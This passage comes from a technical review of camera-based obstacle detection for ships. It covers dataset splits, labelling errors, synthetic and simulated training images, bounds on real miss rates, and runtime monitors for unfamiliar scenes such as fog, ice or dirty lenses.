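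*Protocol before progress* (2026), a study of software that predicts ships' movements from AIS data, takes a stricter approach. It splits the data separately by vessel, date and region, so a researcher can find out whether new ships, later dates or new regions cause problems. The regional split removes 37% of the data because it excludes records that cross the boundary. A camera dataset could use the same three splits to test a detector on new ships, in a later season and in new waters.

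Splitting by voyage requires knowing which voyage each image came from, and WUTDet's seven-digit file names do not identify the voyage. To handle missing sequence labels, *SEALECT* (2026) used a network to measure how similar images are and kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split. It also removed 630 training images that were too similar to test images. This method catches repeated views but may treat two pictures of the same boat from different angles as unrelated.

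### Missing and wrong labels

Unlabelled boats in test images distort a detector's score. Suppose an image contains ten boats, but the labeller marked only the nearest eight. A detector that finds seven of these and misses both distant boats gets a recall of 7 in 8, or 88%, although it found only 7 of 10. A detector that also finds one of the distant boats is marked as having raised a false alarm. The same omission in training images teaches the detector to treat distant boats as background.

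In Liang and colleagues' results for WUTDet, every detector scored higher in fog than in normal conditions, although they write that all detectors got worse in fog. The best one reached 72.9% in fog and 71.9% in normal conditions. The fog images contain an average of 2.9 labelled ships, compared with 4.0 in normal images. This is probably because people can't label ships hidden by fog, so the test never counts them as misses. There may also have been fewer ships around when it was foggy. Radar or AIS recordings from the same moment would show which explanation is right, at least for vessels that these systems detect.

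Careful checking finds many labelling errors. After a professional company labelled LaRS, the researchers trained networks on the data, looked for large disagreements, and corrected 210 images as a result. They then inspected every moving obstacle by hand and corrected about 3,600 more errors. *ABOShips* (2021), a dataset with 41,967 labelled objects, also includes a relabelling step.

Correcting labels can help more than using a better network. In MaCVi's thermal contest, the third-placed team found inconsistent labels for wind turbines. Fixing them raised the team's mAP by 2.7 points, the largest gain from any single technique in the contest.

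### Averages that hide the rare cases

Water and sky fill most of an image taken at sea, and networks find them easily. In MaCVi's contest for small onboard computers, the winning network reached an average IoU of 93.8% over water, sky and obstacles. It still missed 30% of the moving obstacles, and 37% of the obstacles it reported on the water were false. Its combined F1 score was 66%, against 67% for the previous year's winner.

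An overall score can also hide failures on rare classes. If a test set contains 970 ships and 30 swimmers, a detector that finds 95% of the ships and none of the swimmers has a recall of 92%. Separate results for each class would show this failure. They can also show that an error is less serious than it looks. In *LaRS*, the best network's recognition score for moving obstacles was below 30%, but rose to 45% when the researchers ignored the type of obstacle. Many of the errors were rowing boats or paddle boards labelled as ordinary boats, which matters less to a lookout than missing them.

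Separate results for each condition are equally necessary, because a detector's scores can differ between conditions. The best detector on WUTDet scored 71.9% in normal conditions and 65.5% in rain. Neither Liang and colleagues nor the MaCVi organisers publish results for combinations of conditions, such as a small boat in rain at night. WUTDet has only 694 rain images for validation and testing, so dividing them further by boat size and time of day would leave few for each combination.

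An overall figure also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Let a detector miss 4% of objects in clear weather, 15% in rain and 25% in fog. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average miss rate of 14.7%. If the ship's route has 85% clear weather, 10% rain and 5% fog, the expected rate is

0.85 × 4% + 0.10 × 15% + 0.05 × 25% = 6.2%

Both averages are correct for their own mix, but the officer in fog needs to know the 25%.

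### Collecting and weighting rare cases

The most direct way to fill a gap in coverage is to collect images of the missing conditions. The LaRS researchers searched public videos for scenes that other datasets lacked, using phrases such as "polar kayaking" and "night-time boat ride". They also ran an existing network on the videos and picked out frames in which it missed obstacles or mistook reflections for them. The resulting collection is good for finding weaknesses, but a network's average score on it does not estimate the miss rate on a voyage, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult frames.

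Reweighting makes better use of the rare images that already exist. The winner of MaCVi's LaRS contest repeated images with rare classes during training. If a class appears in a fraction f of the images, the training program uses each of them r times as often, where

r = √(0.25 / f), but never less than 1

A class that appears in 1% of images gets r = 5, so training uses those images five times as often. In the LaRS training set, that would be 26 images. If they show swimmers, the network adjusts its weights to swimmers more often, but the repeated images add no new swimmers, lighting or wave conditions.

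Another method is to give errors on obstacles more weight during training. The winner of the onboard-computer contest first trained its network with obstacles weighted three times as heavily as water or sky. The network found 78% of moving obstacles with a precision of 57%. After further training with equal weights, it found 70% with a precision of 63%. The extra weight seems to have reduced misses but increased false alarms, though the longer training may also have contributed to the difference.

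### What a fleet of cameras adds

A maker with cameras on hundreds of merchant ships can collect far more than any research team. Suppose 500 ships each record 20 sightings a day, with the shares assumed for the grid. In a year they collect 3.65 million sightings:

| Cell | In 10,000 sightings | In a fleet-year |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ship, over 2 km, clear day, sea state 2 | about 420 | over 150,000 |
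| Kayak, 500 m to 2 km, clear day, sea state 2 | about 3 | over 1,000 |
| Swimmer, under 500 m, rainy night, sea state 4 | almost certainly none | 1 or 2 |

The fleet collects enough images of kayaks in good weather to be useful, rather than just a handful. These images also cover different coasts, seasons, boat designs and camera installations, which should reduce the domain gap. But the fleet records only one or two swimmers a year, and doubling its size would raise that to perhaps three. One or two are too few for training, and certainly too few to set some aside for testing.

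Those swimmers are also hard to find in the recordings. With one camera on each ship, the ships together produce 4.4 million hours of video a year, so nobody can watch it all. If the software saves a clip only when the detector reports something, it discards the encounters that the detector missed. The maker can recover some of them by also saving clips when radar or AIS indicates an object that the detector has not reported. This works for a fishing vessel but rarely for a swimmer, a kayak or a log. Crew reports can add objects that people noticed.

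Even an archive from several ships may contain no examples of a rare event. *Computer Vision-Based Early Detection of Container Loss at Sea* (2026) uses 100 one-minute videos from 11 Pacific International Lines ships, recorded by cameras facing the container stacks. None shows a container going overboard, so the system looks for small movements that may precede a loss. A hundred minutes of footage is far too little to estimate how often containers fall, and a whole fleet's archive might well include a few cases. Night footage from another ship of a lost container drifting low in the water would be even harder to find.

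For such cases, a maker can stage encounters with towed containers and floating dummies. BSH and the German sea rescue service plan to do this with real swimmers. A day of trials can produce dozens of approaches at chosen distances, and the testers know where the object is, so they can label it even in frames where it is barely visible. But they cannot arrange for fog or sea state 5 on the day, and they would not put a swimmer in front of a ship in either condition.

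## Synthetic and simulated images for training and validation

Ship cameras rarely record a scene such as a swimmer ahead of the ship on a rainy night, and staging one is too dangerous, but software can produce images of it. The software can render the scene from 3D models, alter a real photograph, or generate the whole image with a neural network. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark were early users of rendering for this purpose. *Bolstering Maritime Object Detection with Synthetic Data* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2022) describes software that produces labelled images of situations that would be hard or dangerous to film, and lets users add new object classes.

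### Rendering a simulated sea

A game engine can generate camera images from 3D models of ships, shore and water. *MMUSV-Sim* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of this kind for small unmanned vessels. The user picks an island, port or open-sea setting, places vessels from a library of more than 30 models between 3 and 300 metres long, and sets the time of day, weather and waves. The user can change any one of these while keeping the rest of the scene the same.

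The simulator calculates each vessel's bounding box from its stored position and shape, so nobody has to draw it. It can also label a ship that fog or an island hides completely, which people labelling photographs cannot do. Labels for hidden ships are useful for testing, but a detector trained on them would learn to report ships where the sensor data shows none. Li and colleagues therefore train on vessels that returned at least one lidar point and test on all vessels within 200 metres.

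Automatic labels may also follow a different rule from human ones. In *Comparing Photorealism in Game Engines for Synthetic Maritime Computer Vision Datasets*, Sharma, Carrillo-Perez and Barnes (2024) labelled the same rendered harbour images by hand and with the game engine's tool. The tool included the underwater part of the hull, which the human labellers of the real images had left out. This difference alone lowered a detector's mAP by almost 10 points.

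Rendering usually gets the geometry right, but it simplifies how water and materials behave:

- Waves: in Li and colleagues' simulator, vessels follow set paths, and software adds heave, roll and pitch in proportion to the wave setting and the vessel's size. It does not calculate how the water moves the hull, so the camera may tilt at the wrong moment relative to the wave that hides a swimmer.
- Glitter: real glints come from ripples a few centimetres long. If the water model is coarser than that, the engine has to imitate them with a surface pattern, which may move and flash differently.
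- Thermal contrast: a thermal image depends on the temperatures of hull, engine and water, which an ordinary 3D model does not contain. Of the six marine simulators that Li and colleagues compare, only one produces thermal images.
- Lidar: the gaps between beams are easy to reproduce. How much light the water absorbs, and when spray returns a false point, needs a separate model.
- Radar: Li and colleagues' simulated radar traces rays to find which objects are in view and how far away they are. A model limited to this would show a fibreglass yacht clearly in any sea. It would have put *Ouzo* on the ferry's screen, although the real radar recording contained no trace of her.

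### Altering real images

A cheaper method is to cut objects out of real photographs and paste them into others. Nemati (2025), in *Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation*, used this to raise the number of sailing boats in a training set from 1,216 to about 3,800. The user controls the object, its position and its size, and the software can label the object automatically because it placed it.

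A pasted boat keeps the light, blur and reflection of its original photograph, which may not match the new one. It can also be the wrong size for its new position. With the camera from the earlier range examples, a 10-metre boat whose waterline is 80 pixels below the horizontal is 1,000 metres away and appears about 40 pixels wide. If the software pastes the same cut-out with its waterline 160 pixels below the horizontal, where the range is 500 metres, the boat should be about 80 pixels wide. If it stays 40 pixels wide, it looks like a 5-metre boat with the details of a 10-metre one.

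Other software changes the conditions and leaves the objects in place, so the original labels still apply. Nemati's data include images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) altered to show night, haze, rain or snow. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. *SafeSea* (2023) describes a method that repaints only the water around a boat, for example as a stormy sea, and then discards images in which the boat has changed. The boat still sits as it did in calm water, without the spray and steep angles of a real storm.

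Changing the type of sensor is harder because the original image lacks some of the information the new sensor would record. *From visible imagery to synthetic short-wave infrared for maritime ship detection* reports rendering colour images and translating them into short-wave infrared. The translated images helped when real infrared images were scarce, but they could keep details specific to visible light. Translating into long-wave thermal images would be more fundamentally limited because a colour photograph does not record whether a black hull is warm or cold. The network can only fill in what was typical of its training images.

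### Generating whole scenes with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise that developers add to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text description and often by a layout. The generator in *Neptune-X* takes a description of the scene, a box and class for each object, and a mask showing where the water is.

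The requested layout then serves as the label, so the label is correct only if the model has followed the layout. The researchers mention ships hanging in mid-air as a typical error of earlier generators, and they added a component that links each object to the water around it. But a detector that searched the new generator's images for the requested objects reached an mAP of only 17%, probably because some objects were missing, misplaced or hard to recognise. The researchers therefore filter the images with two other networks, one of which checks that each box contains the right class. This removes bad labels, but it may also remove correctly drawn boats that are hard to recognise, and such boats are valuable for training.

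A diffusion model generates images without an underlying 3D scene, so a boat's size may not match its distance, its reflection may not match the sun, and there are no matching lidar or radar data. Rare scenes are also scarce in the data used to train the generator. The images used to train *Neptune-X* include few night scenes and few floating objects, so when it generates a container at night, it relies on few marine examples and whatever its general-purpose base model had learned.

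### Do synthetic images improve detection of real objects?

To test whether synthetic images help, researchers can train one detector with them and another without them, then run both on the same real images. *Leveraging synthetic imagery for collision-at-sea avoidance* (2019) cites road-driving experiments in which training on a mixture of real and synthetic images worked better than training on either alone. In *SimuShips*, Raza, Prokopova and colleagues (2022) mixed real maritime images with 9,471 rendered images of a route near Turku. The table compares their result with newer ones. Each row has its own measure and test images, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

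| Experiment | Synthetic data | Real data only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Rendered images | 61.4% | 61.8% |
| *Neptune-X*, YOLOv10 | Diffusion images | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| *Neptune-X*, YOLOv11 | Diffusion images | 41.3% | 44.4% |
| *Neptune-X*, YOLOv12 | Diffusion images | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| Nemati | GAN images and pasted objects | 80% | 89% |
| Li and colleagues, 10% of the real data | Rendered lidar | 7.4% | 38.1% |
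| Li and colleagues, all the real data | Rendered lidar | 55.1% | 76.6% |

Raza and colleagues report a 2.9% relative improvement in recall, from 56.1% to 57.7%, but precision fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. Nemati's nine-point gain is hard to interpret because the network also changed and there were only 50 test images. Adding only the method for weighting synthetic images against real ones raised the score from 80% to 81%.

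The *Neptune-X* gains are more convincing because they appear in three detectors and the test set has 2,380 images. YOLOv11 improved in every class and condition, most of all where it had been weakest. YOLOv10 reached 43.1% with 5,000 images picked because they were difficult for the detector, compared with 41.5% with 5,000 picked at random. Increasing the number of images from 10,000 to 20,000 brought little further improvement.

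Li and colleagues trained their lidar detector on simulated data and then on real data, for a gain of 31 points with a tenth of the real data and 21 points with all of it. *Impact of Synthetic Images in the Training of Neural Networks* reports a stronger version of this pattern in aerial images of vessels, where synthetic images helped with small training sets and did harm with large ones. A detector probably learns a lot from approximate examples when it has few real ones, but mainly learns their errors when it has many.

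None of the maritime camera experiments in the table includes a detector trained on synthetic images alone. Outside shipping, *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports that training only on synthetic images was insufficient, even with up to 500 synthetic images compared with 160 real ones. The most notable improvement came from adding synthetic images to 10% of the real data.

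A better average score can also come with more missed obstacles. Zhang, Armin and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation*, trained three segmentation networks on real images alone, on real images with ordinary alterations such as flips and brightness changes, and on real images with diffusion images made by their own method. They tested all the networks on real images from MODS. Each cell gives the share of obstacles missed, followed by the share of reported obstacles that were false.

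| Network | Real images only | With ordinary alterations | With diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 2.8% / 12.2% | 3.3% / 11.0% | 5.0% / 6.9% |
| Mask2Former | 1.9% / 24.5% | 5.3% / 19.5% | 6.3% / 20.2% |
| SAM-Adapter | 4.2% / 7.2% | 3.4% / 5.3% | 3.3% / 5.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generated images consistently improve segmentation. But with them, two of the three networks raised fewer false alarms and missed more obstacles, and Mask2Former missed more than three times as many as before. Only DeepLabV3+ was clearly more precise with the generated images than with ordinary image alterations, which need almost no extra resources. A maker of an electronic lookout would need to compare miss rates at the same false alarm rate before calling any of these results an improvement.

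### Why test evidence needs more than training does

All these experiments use real images to test whether the synthetic ones were useful, so nobody has to prove that the synthetic images are realistic. For example, a synthetic boat without a reflection does no harm in a training set if the detector then finds more real boats.

When a maker uses synthetic images to estimate a miss rate, there is no later check of that kind. If simulated swimmers stand out more clearly than real ones, the estimate will be too low and the test will not reveal the error. The maker therefore needs separate evidence that the detector responds to simulated scenes as it would to real ones. The difference between simulated and real data, which Heslinga (2024) calls the "reality gap", is one source of the domain gap.

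Raza and colleagues' results show how large the domain gap can become. Their detector trained on both real and simulated images found 84% of the objects in the simulated test images but only 58% of those in the real ones. Testing it only on simulated images would have given a miss rate of 16% instead of 42%. Part of the difference comes from leakage between the training and test sets, because the researchers split their images at random and many were weather variants of the same scenes. The detector trained only on real images found 56% of the real objects but only 27% of the simulated ones. The gap therefore depends on the detector as well as the simulator, and the maker has to measure it again after retraining. Using the same simulator for training and testing is especially risky.

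Raza and colleagues' real and simulated images show different scenes, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the scenes were. Sharma and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by rebuilding 52 real photographs of a harbour basin in Bremerhaven, using a true-to-scale model of the site and ship models matched to the originals. A detector trained on real images scored an mAP of 76.5% on the 701 real validation images. When the replicas replaced their 52 originals, the score fell to 72.3% at best.

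That 4.2-point drop probably understates the gap between the replicas and their originals, since only 52 of the 701 images were replaced. If mAP were a simple average over images, the replicas would have had to score 57 points below their originals to cause it. mAP is not calculated that way, so measuring the gap would require scoring the 52 pairs separately.

A small gap would not prove that the simulated water is realistic either. In one of the two game engines, replacing the simulated water with a flat surface raised the score from 71.7% to 72.0%. Large ships photographed from a rooftop are apparently recognisable whatever the water looks like, but a person's head between waves would not be.

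### A bound on the real miss rate

Matched pairs allow a maker to turn a simulated miss rate into a cautious statement about the real one. Every object that the detector misses at sea falls into one of two groups: it either misses the simulated copy as well, or it finds the copy. The first group cannot be larger than the total number of simulated misses. It follows that

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + gap term

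where the gap term is the share of pairs in which the detector finds the simulated object but misses the real one.

For example, a maker records 200 approaches to a kayak in daylight and light waves, then rebuilds each one in the simulator:

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found at sea | 176 | 6 |
| Missed at sea | 12 | 6 |

The simulated miss rate is 12 in 200, or 6%. The gap term is also 12 in 200, so the two add up to a bound of 12%. The real miss rate, 18 in 200 or 9%, is below this bound. Subtracting the 6 opposite cases would give exactly 9%, but this would work elsewhere only if errors in the two directions cancelled out in the same proportion.

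The 200 pairs are also only a sample, so the gap term in these conditions can be bounded only at about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. If the maker simulates 10,000 more approaches of the same kind and the detector still misses 6%, the upper bound on its real miss rate is about 15.5%. Even a million simulated approaches without a miss could not bring that bound below 9.5%, because more simulation does not reduce the gap term. The real trial alone supports a tighter bound of about 13%, so the simulation adds nothing here.

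### Why the gap is least known for rare scenes

Simulation would be more valuable for the swimmer on a rainy night. If the detector missed 20% of simulated swimmers in those conditions, adding the kayak's gap term would give a bound of 29.5%, but nobody has measured that gap for swimmers, rain or darkness. If the simulator leaves out water drops on the camera window, the detector might miss half of the real swimmers whose simulated copies it finds. The gap term would then be 40% and the bound 60%.

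Measuring the relevant gap between simulation and reality requires real recordings of swimmers on rainy nights. A maker with enough of these recordings could test the detector on them directly. The simulator is therefore easiest to check in conditions with plenty of real recordings, where simulated images are least needed.

As a partial solution, the maker can measure the gap between simulated and real results for a kayak in rain, a floating dummy at night and a small boat in rough water. If the gap grows with each added difficulty, the simulated result for all of them together is not very trustworthy. If the gap stays small, that result is more credible but still unproven, because some problems appear only when conditions combine. For example, drops on the window scatter the ship's own deck lights into the camera only when it is both raining and dark, so separate trials in rain and in darkness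 would not reveal the problem.

Developers can also render imitations of existing photographs of rare objects. *SynBASe* contains 1,295 rendered images of swimmers that imitate selected drone images from the SeaDronesSee collection. A maker could do the same with the few images of swimmers that ships' cameras have recorded. Engineers can also check whether the simulated scene is physically realistic. For instance, they can measure how often and for how long waves hide a drifting buoy in real recordings, and compare this with the simulator.

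### Uses that do not depend on an exact miss rate

A simulator can reveal failures even when its miss rates are unreliable. If the detector loses a simulated kayak whenever there is a breakwater behind it, engineers can look for the same problem in real recordings or test with a real kayak in front of a breakwater. Spending some time on a failure that exists only in the simulator is less serious than trusting a detector that wrongly passed in simulation, which could lead to a death.

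Some of these failures are unexpected. In Li and colleagues' simulated lidar tests, vessels at least 100 metres long were the hardest to detect, with an average precision of 30.5% for a single observing boat. The lidar often recorded only part of a large hull, which left its centre and length uncertain. A tester who assumed that large ships are easy to detect might not have planned a real trial with them.

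Simulation also lets an engineer change one factor at a time. At sea, a lower sun usually comes with different traffic and wind. In a simulator, the same boat can approach twenty times while only the sun's height changes, which shows roughly where detection starts to fail. A simulator error that affects all twenty runs equally distorts this comparison less than it distorts the miss rate. But the comparison is still misleading if the simulator renders the changing factor badly, as it may with glitter under a low sun. In *SafeSea*, a detector had trouble finding objects in images whose water had been repainted to look stormy. Both the storm and the repainting could have contributed, so the result is a reason to collect real storm images.

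Simulation also lets developers test dangerous combinations of conditions. A developer can place a kayak behind a turning ship in fog, switch off the thermal camera halfway through the approach, and repeat this a thousand times with small variations. If the simulated detections fail in realistic ways, these runs can show whether the tracking software keeps the kayak's track through a short gap in detections and whether the alarm comes early enough. The developer can then repeat the worst few runs at sea with a towed dummy, in clear weather and at a safe distance, to see which failures recur. A later section covers DNV's recommended practice on simulation models.

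## Recognising unknown obstacles and unfamiliar scenes

Developers can simulate a kayak in fog or tow a dummy in front of a ship, but they can only test situations they have thought of. Ships also meet objects and conditions that were in neither the training images nor the tests. A container drifting on a clear day may belong to no class the detector was trained on, but the scene is familiar and the image is good, so the detector is as reliable as usual for everything else in it. When sea ice, dense fog or dried salt on the lens makes the whole scene unfamiliar, all of the detector's boxes are unreliable, and water without a box may not be empty.

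Engineers call both unknown obstacles and unfamiliar scenes out-of-distribution, because they differ materially from the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to catch a network's errors while it is running. It distinguishes the two kinds of input because they need different remedies. It also describes a case in between, in which the object belongs to a trained class but appears in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck. A capsized yacht would be the marine equivalent.

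### Why the detector misses the container but trusts the fog

If a drifting container appears in some training images but the labellers had no class for it, the detector learns to treat it as background, as it does with unlabelled boats. If no training image shows a container, the detector may give it a low score for every class, and the confidence threshold then removes the box. In both cases, the screen looks the same as it would for empty water.

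Sometimes a detector reports an object but mislabels it. In the *LaRS* tests, one network labelled rowing boats as ordinary boats. More seriously, it often labelled small buoys, swimmers and animals as water, although it had been trained to recognise all three.

A typical classifier can still give high confidence scores in an unfamiliar scene because it divides 100% among the classes it knows, with no share for "none of these". An ice floe that only faintly resembles a hull can therefore score 95% for "ship" if every other class fits even worse. Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so raising the confidence threshold does not reliably remove such errors.

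### Treating whatever interrupts the water as an obstacle

A detector that can recognise water can treat everything else on the surface as an obstacle, without identifying it. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* describes an early version of this approach that uses no trained object classes. Its software estimates the water's appearance from the current image while dividing that image into regions. It could in principle detect a floating piece of wood or a scuba diver without training examples of either.

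Current systems use trained segmentation networks. In the LaRS tests, an obstacle counts as found if the network labels more than 70% of its area as obstacle, and each separate patch of open water that the network labels as obstacle counts as a false alarm. The table combines results from *LaRS*, *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* and *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*.

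| Network | Obstacles found (recall) | Reports that were right (precision) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterFormer (2025) | 88% | 82% | 1.7, on a high-end graphics card |
| KNet (2023) | 80% | 68% | 4.2, on a graphics processor |
| DSOS-Net (2026) | 70% | 63% | 67, on a small onboard computer |
| RSOS-Net (2025) | 68% | 66% | 85, on a small onboard computer |
| newlight (2026) | 76% | 32% | 130, on a small onboard computer |

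WaterFormer is slow, but a ship at 10 knots moves only 3 metres between the images the network processes. A merchant ship has the space and power for a graphics card, so the results from the small computers matter mainly for small uncrewed boats. The last row shows how a network can raise its recall by producing more false alarms. A network that labels the entire image as obstacle finds every object and gets only one false alarm per image, because all the water forms a single patch. The contest organisers therefore multiply the detection score by a measure of how well the labelled areas match the true ones.

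None of these figures is a detection rate for unknown objects, because the moving obstacles in the LaRS test images belong to the same eight types as those in the training images. To measure this, a tester could remove every paddle board from the training data and count how many in the test images the network still labels as obstacles. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a lidar dataset for roads, similarly keeps its unusual objects out of the training data. Without a comparable marine test, a claim that segmentation finds "anything on the water" is based on how the method works rather than on measured results.

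### Reflections, wakes and false obstacles

Software that treats everything except water as an obstacle has more trouble with reflections and wakes, because it cannot rule them out for not looking like a boat. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) warns that frequent false detections make a small vessel slow down so often that the system becomes useless for autonomous navigation. The paper's training method reduced false detections on wakes, glitter and reflections, but the network still missed thin structures such as masts. When a wave hides a yacht's hull, the mast may be the only part in view.

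Movement can also help distinguish reflections from real boats, because ripples make a reflection change from frame to frame differently from a real boat. Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, gave a network several recent frames instead of one. On the MODS images, this cut false detections by 41% overall and by more than 53% in the danger zone close to the boat, while recall stayed high.

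On the more varied LaRS images, however, the same network scored an F1 of 62.1%, against 61.6% for its single-frame version. The LaRS researchers suspect that the single-frame version had already learned to handle reflections from the larger training set. The extra frames still helped at night, so they seem most useful when a single image is ambiguous.

Yalcin and Ekenel instead filter the detector's output with software designed to recognise reflections. The filter removed 35% of the false detections and 1.65% of the correct ones. That is a good trade-off on average, but a shipowner would need to know whether the lost detections were of large boats in a harbour or small ones ahead of the ship.

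*LaRS* also reports results by condition. Strong reflections and darkness lowered the scores substantially, and the worst results came from scenes with rain, dirty lenses, and floating plants or debris. The networks did best in scenes with glitter, fog or wakes, which is surprising because researchers often blame these for false detections. Missing labels may partly explain the result for fog, as they probably do in WUTDet.

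### Shape instead of appearance

Stereo cameras and lidar can detect an obstacle by its height above the surface, whatever it looks like, but the obstacles for which this method is most needed are often too low. According to *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles*, stereo methods detect only obstacles that rise well above the water and are likely to miss those that are partly submerged or have little surface texture. A container floating with half a metre above the water may have both problems.

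Many road lidar methods remove the ground points and group the rest into objects. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* reports that this step depends heavily on its settings, gives noisy results and misses many smaller objects. Water returns few laser pulses, so there is less to remove at sea, but the surface is not flat. Setting the cut-off height above the wave crests to avoid false alarms also removes a log that floats lower than the crests.

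### Open-set detection

Open-set detectors are designed to find objects of both known and unknown classes. *OoDDINO* (2025), which applies the idea to road scenes, describes detectors such as GroundingDINO that learn to match parts of an image to written descriptions. A user could search for a "floating container" without collecting labelled images of containers at sea. But somebody still has to think of the description, and *OoDDINO* notes that these detectors remain limited by the variety of their training data.

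One entry in the 2025 MaCVi maritime vision contest used an open-vocabulary network of this kind. It scored 32% on moving obstacles, compared with 39% for the winner, but processed about ten images a second to the winner's one. The organisers consider the approach promising for rare cases, although the contest tested only the usual eight types of obstacle.

A network can also leave an area unlabelled when no class fits well enough. In the *LaRS* tests, such areas made up about 24% of the predictions on moving obstacles. Counting them as obstacles and ignoring object types gave one network an F1 of 71%, close to the 73% of KNet, the best of the networks that only separate water, sky and obstacles. It is therefore safer to avoid an area that the network cannot name than to ignore it. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* reports that, on roads, methods that learn to recognise unknown objects from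 unlabelled areas have done poorly on truly unusual ones, because they depend on similar objects having appeared in those areas during training.

### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is software that checks the detector while it is in use. Many monitors calculate how unfamiliar an input is and warn above a threshold. The simplest use the network's raw class scores, written z₁, z₂ and so on. The maximum softmax score is the largest share after the network converts these into shares that add up to 100%:

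S = max e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The idea is that an unfamiliar input should fit no class well, so its largest share should be low. The conversion uses only the differences between the raw scores, though, and discards how high they were. The energy score keeps that information:

E = −ln Σ e^(zⱼ)

A higher energy means a less familiar input. (The general formula also has a scaling constant, the temperature, which is set to 1 here.) The invented example below has three classes:

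| Input | Raw score: ship | Raw score: yacht | Raw score: buoy | Maximum softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship in clear weather | 8 | 2 | 1 | 99.7% | −8.0 |
| Ice floe | 3 | −3 | −4 | 99.7% | −3.0 |

Each raw score is 5 lower for the floe than for the ship, so the shares are identical, and a monitor that uses the maximum softmax score would treat both as certain. A monitor that warns above an energy of −5 would flag this floe but could miss one that produced high raw scores. Some detectors score each class separately instead of dividing 100% among the classes, but they can also give an unfamiliar object a high score.

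The Mahalanobis distance uses the features, the list of numbers that the network calculates just before the class scores. An engineer runs the training images through the network and records the average features μ of each class and how the features vary around it, in a covariance matrix C. For a new input with features f, the distance to the nearest class is

D = min √((f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ))

The formula measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for features that vary together. With two independent features whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, a difference of 3 in the first gives a distance of 1.5, which is common. The same difference in the second gives a distance of 6, which hardly ever occurs in the training data.

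These scores suit unfamiliar scenes better than unknown obstacles. If the detector draws no box around a container, a monitor that checks each box will miss it too. A monitor can use the average features of the whole image instead, but a container 20 pixels wide barely changes that average. Fog changes every part of the image, so it is much easier to detect this way.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. A monitor may warn about a ship painted in an unusual colour that the detector has found, yet give no warning when the detector misses an ordinary grey boat in drizzle. They therefore recommend testing how well a monitor catches wrong outputs for each kind of threat identified in the safety analysis.

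### Measuring visibility and lens condition

For known causes of failure, the ship can measure the cause itself. The contrast law from the earlier discussion of fog also works in reverse. If a landmark at distance d keeps a fraction c of its clear-air contrast, the visibility is

V = d × ln 0.02 / ln c

If a lighthouse 1,500 metres away keeps 10% of its contrast, the estimated visibility is about 2,550 metres. The estimate also depends on how the sun lights the landmark. Far from land, the ship needs a separate visibility sensor or another reference, such as the sharpness of the horizon.

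Dirt on the camera window stays on the same pixels while the sea moves past, so software can measure the sharpness of each part of the image over several minutes and flag the parts that stay blurred while their neighbours are sharp. An even film of salt blurs everything equally, so this check misses it, but a second camera with an overlapping view can reveal it. Counting the pixels at maximum brightness shows how much of the view is lost to glare. A light sensor and a wind gauge can show whether conditions are within the limits that Jokela and Kauvo set for their electronic lookout.

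Such monitors are easier to test than an energy score, because an engineer can spray salt water on the window and check the response. An officer also learns more from "visibility 800 metres" than from "energy −3". But the monitors catch only the causes that engineers have listed, so they would not flag ice on a bright, clear day.

Another kind of monitor tracks the vessel itself. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes learned models that predict a vessel's future state and whether that state will be out-of-distribution. Their performance varied between vessels and with the noise in the data. The models can warn early that the vessel is about to behave abnormally, but they do not check whether the camera's output is right.

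### Why most warnings are false

Engineers often set a monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of familiar images. At one decision a second, this gives 3,600 × 0.01 = 36 false alarms an hour. With one unfamiliar scene in 100 hours, the crew will receive about 3,600 false alarms and, if the monitor detects the scene, one real warning. Only about 0.03% of the warnings are real. False alarms dominate even when the monitor works as designed, because familiar scenes are so much more common.

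To raise no more than one false alarm in ten hours at one decision per second, the monitor could wrongly flag only one decision in 36,000. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor for camera images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, describes each image in one sentence. The monitor converts the sentence into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for 1,000 ordinary images. If even the closest match differs too much, the monitor raises an alert.

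The monitor flagged all 10 artificially edited scenes, which included ice sheets, floating containers and a dock on fire. With only 10 scenes, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The monitor also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. It makes a decision every one to two seconds, so a 4% false-alarm rate would mean 72 to 144 false alarms an hour.

Smoothing over time can remove many false alarms. If the monitor warns only after three flagged seconds in a row, and false flags occur independently 1% of the time, the chance of a false alarm at any given second is 0.01³, or one in a million. That is about one false alarm in 280 hours. A fog bank that lasts ten minutes triggers a warning even if the monitor flags only 60% of those seconds.

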